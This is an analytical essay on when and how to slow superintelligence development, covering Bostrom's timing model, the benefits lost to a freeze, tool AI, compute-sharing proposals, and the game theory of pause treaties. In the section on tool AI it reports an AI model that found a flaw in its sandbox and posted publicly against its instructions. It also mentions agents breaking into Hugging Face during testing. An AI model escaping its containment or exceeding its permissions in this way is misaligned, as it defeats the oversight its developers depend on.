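If the system is five years away and safety research progresses by 10% a year until then, the best final pause lasts 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 3 years for 80%. If people could also shorten those five years, the best plan at a 20% risk would be to skip them entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. At an 80% risk, shortening them would not help.

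The best length of the pause also depends on what researchers find. In another version, nobody knows how risky the system is, and researchers test it as they work. A dangerous system usually fails the tests, but researchers can't reliably use them to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, tests shorten the pause because a system that keeps passing can launch sooner.

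The argument for a late pause is reasonable, but the size of its advantage depends on rates that Bostrom chose and nobody has measured. His model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so that studying the finished system beforehand is safe. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an internal test, and Christiano's main worry about a late stop is that somebody will steal the system while its makers study it. If this period of study is itself dangerous, some of the caution has to come earlier.

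A late pause is also possible only if someone is able to stop. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on safety work, but he notes that any lead is currently only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. They would probably have to prepare such a deal during the first phase, since a pause of a few months leaves little time to negotiate one.

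### Who gains from an early arrival

The best date for superintelligence depends on a person's age and health, so the same slowdown could be good for a 25-year-old and bad for her grandmother. According to the table of thresholds, a healthy young adult facing a 20% risk should prefer to wait if research cuts that risk by even a tenth of a percentage point a year. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should wait only if that risk falls by more than 8 points a year.

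Bostrom argues that the poor and the miserable, like the old and the ill, have less to lose and more to gain from an earlier launch. Some ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, and he argues that this favours launching earlier. An opposing view is that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so the young, who have not, deserve more protection from a risky launch. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

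Many old people would accept a later date for their grandchildren's sake. But grandchildren also want their grandparents to live, so he expects these feelings to roughly cancel out.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, where much of the debate was about its narrow view of what people want. One commenter argued that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, none of which a count of healthy years captures. Another objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. A third partly defended the paper's focus, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and citing falling birth rates as evidence.

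Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it was worth finding out what the view implies because it could be part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several theories each have some votes. He agreed that people want their children to live happily, but said they want the same for their parents. He suggested that AI might help people understand the world, since most technology is already a black box to its users. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

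That last concession can make a large difference. One participant in the debate proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, this assumption would lengthen the wait from 8 months to almost 11 years and cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

The omission is clearer in a footnote to the paper, which allows readers to interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. A 20% chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certain death of 20% of people, even though in the second case survivors could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares about that has a reason to wait longer than the model suggests.

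In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises a further objection, that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody takes such a gamble. He doubts that they would, since he thinks an average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He also complains that Bostrom can always disown the reckless conclusions by saying that he only calculated what one ethical view implies.

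The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides about her own life, but whoever launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice, whoever makes it. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should make it. A slowdown also raises a problem of consent, because a majority that chose to wait would be deciding for the people who die in the meantime.

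### When future people count

Haggstrom finds the paper uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised how many people could live in the far future. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. If a good future could last a billion years, for example, a delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of it, so it would be worth waiting roughly that long to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In a later paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

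The waiting rule still applies on this view, but m is now the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. Individual deaths during the delay no longer determine m, because others will be born and enjoy the future instead. If m were 0.1% and the risk from AI 20%, waiting would be worthwhile as long as research cut the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points a year, a tenth of the threshold in the original example.

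The two papers don't contradict each other, since they count different people. Simply adding up lives can let the impersonal view overwhelm the other, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now. A moral parliament, in which each moral view gets a share of the votes, would limit the impersonal view's influence. Under either method, someone who gives the future any substantial weight should accept a longer delay than the 2026 paper suggests.

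### How credible is the gain in lifespan?

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people copy their minds into computers. But the figure assumes that medicine stops ageing altogether and that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, the average would still be 176 years and the tolerable risk in the now-or-never model would still be 77%, but the other nine would be risking their lives without getting the treatment.

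Bostrom addresses the possibility of a smaller gain with an example of 20 extra years of life, where the tolerable risk is still 33%. That is a good reply to someone who never wants to build superintelligence, but a much weaker one to someone who wants to wait. If people would live 60 more years instead of 40, the ordinary years they live during the wait are no longer negligible. With a 20% risk, a death rate of 2.5% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to almost 11 years. The case against a long delay therefore depends on a very large gain in lifespan, which nobody has yet shown is possible.

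The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about wealth in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner must choose how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times a year's income. The risk from a year of AI is then equivalent to losing 6% of a year's income (1% of six years' income). This is less than the 10% gain, so the planner keeps going. As people get richer, they value extra income less and staying alive more. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should stop after 40 years, when incomes would be 55 times higher and the accumulated risk of extinction would be 33%.

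If extra money loses its value faster than that (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of about 4%. Jones also found that the result is sensitive to this coefficient, and that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality too, because a person who is already rich gains little from another doubling of her income but may still want another decade of life.

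In both models, the case for accepting a large risk comes mainly from medicine. That case is weaker if people can get much of the medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough from weaker AI or ordinary research that slows age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying first than they would face in a 10-year wait today.

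## Which benefits have to wait and which do not

A slowdown delays fewer benefits if people can get much of what they want from AI without stronger general systems. Some benefits need only wider use of existing models, as when a clinic uses a current chatbot to draft its letters. Others need new narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rest need general systems more capable than today's, such as one that could run a whole drug research programme. A limit on frontier training would postpone these benefits for as long as it lasted.

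The same limit would hardly affect narrow systems if it exempted them or if they needed too little compute to reach it. It would also have little effect on wider use of AI, except by holding back new models, which are often cheaper as well as better. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A rule against all new large models would end price cuts of that kind, but companies could still train cheaper models of the same strength if the rule covered only more capable ones.

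### How much capability goes unused

Many supporters of a freeze believe the world has barely begun to use the AI it has. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. In 89% of their organisations, people regularly used AI for at least one business function. Of the organisations using AI, 44% had started to spread it across the enterprise, and the rest were experimenting or running pilots. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to earnings before interest and taxes. About 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant.

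The 37% share had hardly changed since 2025, although the models had improved a great deal. If weak models were the main obstacle, it should have risen. The most successful organisations could mostly buy the same models as everyone else, but they redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. Both facts suggest that much of the models' capability is going unused.

The survey is weaker evidence than its precise percentages make it seem. Most respondents were executives or senior managers judging their own organisations, and McKinsey sells advice on how to use AI. Some firms may be waiting for models that make fewer mistakes, and a freeze would prolong their wait. Earnings are also a poor measure of benefit, because competition can lead firms to pass savings on to customers, and accounts don't record benefits such as a patient understanding her diagnosis better.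 Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

Demand is growing. The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in one year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. This evidence is good support for the claim that much benefit would survive a freeze of a few years, but much weaker support for the same claim about a 20-year freeze, since firms would eventually run out of new things to do with the same models.

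### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal general-purpose models had disproved an almost 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had guessed that, for points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Mathematicians outside the company, including Noga Alon, verified the disproof.

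Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in Townhall that unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved hundreds of open problems. He includes the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. He cites no independent check, and the Clay institute requires two years of scrutiny after publication before it considers an award. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though a person still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

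So at least one major result has passed outside review, many others have passed a mechanical check, and an unknown number of the rest may be wrong. In *Data Insights*, a series by the AI research group Epoch AI, Tara Abrishami reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may also have become more willing to disclose their use of AI, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise in four months.

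A freeze in April would probably have denied mathematicians much of this. A freeze today would not take it away, because the models exist and their makers could release them, but it would mean losing whatever next year's models would have found, which nobody can list in advance. Someone who wants to freeze AI at its present level can always point out that the known benefits are safe, and could have said the same in April.

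Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case for general systems, because a model can work on a proof without a laboratory. Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a large language model, the general kind of system behind chatbots, and slightly more acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Mathematical results can also be delayed a few years without causing deaths. The longer lives in Bostrom's calculation depend on medicine, where there is less evidence that frontier systems are needed. Thayer thinks computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery, and wants the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. But clinical trials of a new cancer drug usually take longer than that, even if a computer designs the drug quickly.

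### Tool AI

If narrow systems can supply many of AI's medical benefits, a government could forbid only the dangerous kind of AI and encourage the rest. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made the fullest case for this approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He calls systems without that combination "tool AI", and thinks they could deliver most of what people want from AI while leaving people in charge. AlphaFold excels at one task and pursues no goals, and a self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Aguirre's category is wider than narrow AI, because it can also include a chatbot that answers questions on any subject and then stops.

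Developers can add autonomy to a model after it has been trained. An engineer can turn a chatbot into an agent, without training a new model, by giving it access to a computer and writing a program that keeps prompting it to take the next step. A regulator would therefore have to watch how people use a system as well as how they build it.

A narrow AI system can also become general gradually. Suppose a company has a model that predicts how proteins fold. Its scientists connect it to a language model so that it can read research papers. Then they let it write code to analyse data, plan experiments and finally operate a robotic laboratory. Each addition makes it better at finding drugs. By the end the company has a general research agent that could probably do machine learning research as well, though no single addition looked like a breach of the rules.

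A system's purpose is a poor guide to its danger. The persistence that helps a model solve hard mathematics problems can also help it escape containment. In July OpenAI reported that the mathematics model behind the Erdős result had spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had then posted publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, against its instructions. The company paused internal access to the model.

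Regulators could test what a tool can do, regardless of its stated purpose, and require fresh approval whenever somebody extends it. A model trained only on protein sequences would pass easily. An AI that could do all of a drug researcher's work would probably fail, so its benefits would have to wait. MIRI's draft treaty allows exceptions for some specialised systems, but any such exception needs a similar boundary between permitted and restricted systems. Tool AI therefore suits the many uses that need one skill, but it is a doubtful solution for work that needs a whole research team's range of skills. Nobody knows how much of future medicine will need that range.

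### Moving compute from research to users

Another way to keep delivering benefits is to change how companies use their chips. In November 2026, Thayer proposed that every frontier developer commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary people instead of "internal self-improvement runs". The White House would bring the companies together to agree on this commitment, and the outside evaluators they have already promised to admit would check that they keep it.

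Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had suggested something similar in September while rejecting a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that committing the "significant majority of compute" to serving people was among the best ways to develop AI safely (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He added that Meta "has made this commitment and other labs can do this as well" (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). It would be hard to tell when Meta had broken this commitment, because "significant majority" does not specify a percentage.

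Thayer writes that by one estimate developers devote less than 40% of their compute to running models for use, but he doesn't name the source. The best primary source for any developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware worked out the split from the costs in that filing. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an estimate based on reported figures.

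| Developer and period | Share of compute serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | Tom's Hardware |

Thayer's figure of 40% fits Anthropic but not OpenAI. The figures for Anthropic cover only paying customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Free use accounted for at most another $640 million of that, which would bring the share spent on users to about 34%. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. To raise the share spent on users to 75% without increasing total spending, Anthropic would have to cut that $5.93 billion to about $2.2 billion, a reduction of more than 60%.

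The compute would still be used, because demand for AI is not being met. Anthropic says in the filing that its customers want more than it can supply, and about a fifth of the respondents in McKinsey's survey said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. Thayer's rule would also cover more than a limit on individual training runs would. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small part of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments account for much of the rest, and a limit on the size of a single run could leave most of them unrestricted.

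But a rule about shares doesn't limit total compute. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. A company that quadrupled its compute and cut the research share from half to a quarter would still have twice as much compute for research. So the proposal can make research slower than it would otherwise have been, but it guarantees a slowdown only if somebody also caps total compute or research compute.

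It would also give companies a reason to relabel their work. An engineer who uses an AI company's model to design its next one is, in a sense, a user. Anthropic uses a single pool of compute for every purpose, so inspectors would need to track the purpose of each job. At Meta, it is also unclear whether advertising counts as serving people. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) excludes ad recommendation systems from its estimate for Meta's frontier lab, but warns that the boundary isn't clear.

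Companies may resist for the simpler reason that they fear losing to rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is unlikely to make Thayer's commitment unless its rivals do too.

### Sharing benefits with other countries

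A government without a frontier AI company might see little to gain from such an agreement, since it would be promising not to catch up while the leading countries kept their advantage. Benefit sharing is meant to make that promise worthwhile by giving states that keep to the limits access to the best permitted models, data centres on their own soil, or part of the revenue from AI. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* includes a related idea, a citizen's dividend.

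Such offers could bring in states that would otherwise stay out. Their membership matters because a company facing strict limits at home might move its data centres to a country with no limits. The other members could also withhold the benefits from a state that cheats. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and the treaty supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology.

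Access to models is the easiest benefit to offer. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, already promises free versions for billions of people, with an auction for those who want to pay for more compute. Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that such access leaves power with whoever owns the computers. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Goodman is criticizing Meta, but governments have even more reason to worry. If a country's hospitals and tax offices relied on models in American data centres, the United States could cut off their access during an unrelated dispute.

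A data centre at home would reduce that dependence, but the main objection to benefit sharing, that it spreads the capability the agreement is meant to contain, is also strongest there. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips that run a permitted model can also help train a forbidden one, and a host government that left the agreement could seize them. Sharing revenue carries less risk, though a government can spend it on chips. Remote access spreads the least capability because the provider can monitor use and cut it off, but a government that fears dependence will value it least for the same reason.

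## What makes a slowdown agreement stable

Shared benefits may persuade a government to sign an agreement, but there is no world police force to make it comply. A stable agreement is one that each party prefers to keep as long as the others do, given what it can observe and how it can respond. A party can leave openly or stay in and cheat secretly, and an agreement is stable only if each party does better by complying than by doing either. Secret cheating is worthwhile if the others are unlikely to notice, or if they would notice too late to do anything about it.

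### Two countries and four outcomes

The payoff table below shows the problem, using numbers from an example by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan (2026) derives these numbers in *Agreements Have a Clock* from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, they share control equally, so each gets half of that 4. The chance of a catastrophe, which destroys all of this value, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's total by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A country that advances alone therefore gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.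 If both pause, each gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and only 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and only 0.6 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing. Promising each other to pause doesn't change these payoffs, so a promise alone is not stable.

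In an assurance game, by contrast, each country prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause. Either monitoring or fear can turn the dilemma into an assurance game, as these payoffs for one country show:

| Version of the game | Both pause | Advance while the rival pauses | Both advance | Pause while the rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Monitors discover half of all secret programmes in time | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
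| One country advancing is as dangerous as two (40%) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Monitoring makes cheating risky. If monitors discover the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With even odds of discovery, it gets 2.1 on average, less than the 2.5 it would get by complying. With these payoffs, even imperfect monitoring deters cheating, as long as the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%.

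Fear can have the same effect without inspectors. If a government thinks its own secret programme has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, a successful breakout is worth only 2.2 to it. With these payoffs, it prefers to pause once it puts that chance above 34%. The government has to fear its own programme, because one that fears races in general but trusts its own engineers to win safely still expects 3.2. The fear also has to be shared, since a country that doesn't feel it will still want to cheat.

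Too much fear of a race can weaken an agreement. If a race had more than about a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to restart development. The rival could work this out, so the threat to restart would no longer deter it from cheating.

Research on climate change gives another reason not to rely on fear. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known threshold for catastrophe can make cooperation worthwhile for each large emitter, provided that enough others cooperate. But Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, and Astrid Dannenberg showed that the prisoner's dilemma returns if nobody knows where the threshold is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which groups contribute money to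 avoid a shared disaster. Groups usually contribute enough if they know the threshold but usually fail if they don't, though they still do better than groups with no threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, so governments are in the same position as the groups that usually fail. However, the players were risking small sums, and a government might be more careful when its country's survival is at stake.

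Mutual racing is also stable, even in an assurance game. If each country expects the other to advance, each should advance, because 1.0 is better than 0.8 or 0.4. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's model, even with enough monitoring, so his results show when countries could keep an agreement but not that they would.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning its own terms must make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply. In one common version, described in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves. Doing less punishes the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members. An agreement to slow AI would automatically include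 this kind of punishment, since the other members could resume development if one left.

Barrett's models suggested that self-enforcing treaties can achieve only a limited amount. A later paper on what should replace the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), argues that a new arrangement must enforce both participation and compliance. These aims can conflict. A heavy penalty deters members from cheating, but if inspectors sometimes accuse innocent countries, it also discourages countries from joining. More accurate inspections deter cheating without making honest countries more reluctant to join, unless the inspections reveal too much.

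The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the standard example of a successful agreement. *Earth stewardship* attributes its success partly to the members' threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. Barrett warns that threats of severe trade restrictions may not be credible, because a country that imposes them also loses trade. The threat would probably work best against small countries that import all their chips and worst against the United States or China, which would have to restrain each other. That may be easier than global climate cooperation, because rivals cooperate more readily when there are few of them and they share a large stake in the outcome.

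### When inspections are a threat

Some countries refuse inspections even though they don't intend to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explains much of the failure of arms control. A country could remove its rivals' fear that it will cheat, a common explanation for the failure, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In their model, if inspections were harmless, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspecting country would discover any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

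Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more by using the information to attack or outbuild the other than by keeping the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two countries cannot make a deal.

Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and could have avoided a war by proving this. But the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he slept. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the most intrusive visits for his own safety, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

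Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on air forces failed because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

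The United States and the Soviet Union compromised on inspections in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. Its negotiators instead proposed monitoring one missile factory with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military was objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

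A limit on the number of AI chips should be easier to agree on than a limit on what people do with them. A very large data centre is hard to hide, so rivals could probably count the biggest ones without inspections. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. States want to limit the military uses of such technology without losing the civilian ones, a general dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. The data centre may also contain a company's most valuable models, and an inspector with enough access to rule out a forbidden training run might learn how to steal one or disable the building.

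Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could carry out inspections and report only whether a country was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and keep secrets. Technical tools that serve the same purpose as the missile sensor could reduce the need for trust. Domestic politics may also make inspections easier to agree on. In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections as a calculated risk when a change of leader or social unrest makes the other side's future behaviour uncertain.

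### How the time to respond runs out

Gan does not include these security costs in his model. He asks how long a country would have to react to a rival's breakout, and how that time changes during a pause.

His example has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, and has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slow research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the ratio is

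catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The ratio is 2 when u is about 3.9. It falls towards 1 as diffusion disappears, so a follower that relies on its own research catches up sooner.

Now suppose that both countries pause for 36 months and continue only their safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore begins from the same position as one that starts on the first day, but with four times the research capacity. The follower would then catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

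The response window is the time a secret programme needs to catch up with the leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, the restart time is zero. As the window shrinks, monitoring that was once fast enough becomes too slow. If inspectors always find a secret programme within ten months, they would find one that began at the start of the pause soon enough. But a programme that began in month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months, possibly before they found it.

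The monitoring has to deter the follower from cheating in the first place. Gan measures it by m, the average rate at which monitors would discover a secret programme, in discoveries per month. The chance of discovering the programme within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and it has to be at least 32%. This gives

m ≥ 0.383 / w

The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5, where 2.2 is a country's gain, compared with a race, if it cheats and no one responds, and 1.5 is its gain if it cooperates. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

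Monitoring also has to be worth its price. In the example, it costs each country 27 times m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. So m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than this:

0.383 / w ≤ 1.5 / 27

This holds as long as the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

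| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed: one discovery every ... months | Cost of that monitoring to each country | Less than the 1.5 gained by cooperating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement. In month 24 they could still monitor each other closely enough to deter cheating, but both would rather race than pay for that monitoring.

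The minimum monitoring deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but if a government cheats anyway, its breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
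|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. To illustrate, Gan applies a cut of about a third, taken from his simulations, to the 10% risk he assumed under the agreement. This lowers the risk to 6.8%, raises the payoff from cooperating to about 2.6, and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when a cheat could no longer catch up before the planned end of the pause. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but that growth shrinks the window, so an agreement that also limited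 new chips should last longer.

An agreement between near equals is harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. It could start if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would then be only 3.45 months. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a secret programme would immediately put the cheating country ahead, and stability would depend on how large a lead it needed to win. In the example, no agreement would be possible if a six-month lead were enough, but cooperation could last until month 12.4 if winning took a 12-month lead.

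### When only one country slows down

Gan also simulates what happens when the leader regulates its own companies while the follower races. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. Under one policy, the leader slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk from its own AI below a ceiling. If the follower did not exist, this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But with the follower racing, it raises the global chance to 97%. Requiring researchers to work with a model from several months earlier has a similar effect, raising the global chance to 87%.

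Both policies slow the leader most when its systems are close to the top of the capability scale, where each month is most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, leaving the world with two very dangerous projects instead of one. Amodei's version of pacing could have the same problem if outside evaluators need longer to check each new model. Some domestic limits avoid it. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the beginning and has its researchers work on safety, the global chance falls to 29%, because they learn a lot before the dangerous period.

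A mutual pause of the same length is barely better, with a 27% chance of catastrophe. Its main advantage is that it can last longer, since a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months lets the follower overtake it. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%. This figure assumes that the first country to finish developing top-level AI also ends the danger from the other's project, for example by intervening to stop it. If the follower finishes its project too, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79%.

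### How far to trust Gan's dates

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint by a single author, Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text. He writes that he checked all the output. He chose the payoffs himself and acknowledges that the values he puts on survival and control are not based on evidence. Several other inputs, including the follower's lag and the 12-month catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2040: Plan A*, so the model is not an independent test of that plan.

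His dates depend heavily on these choices. The payoff table assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but his simulations put it at 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would be too afraid of a race to respond to a breakout during the first six months, so cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to 10.4. If the technology were much safer, with a 25% risk from full-speed development, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

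Gan assumes that a breakout succeeds, and the follower wins its prize, as soon as the follower passes the paused leader. But in his simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the top capability level first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth the risk only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or coerce the other country.

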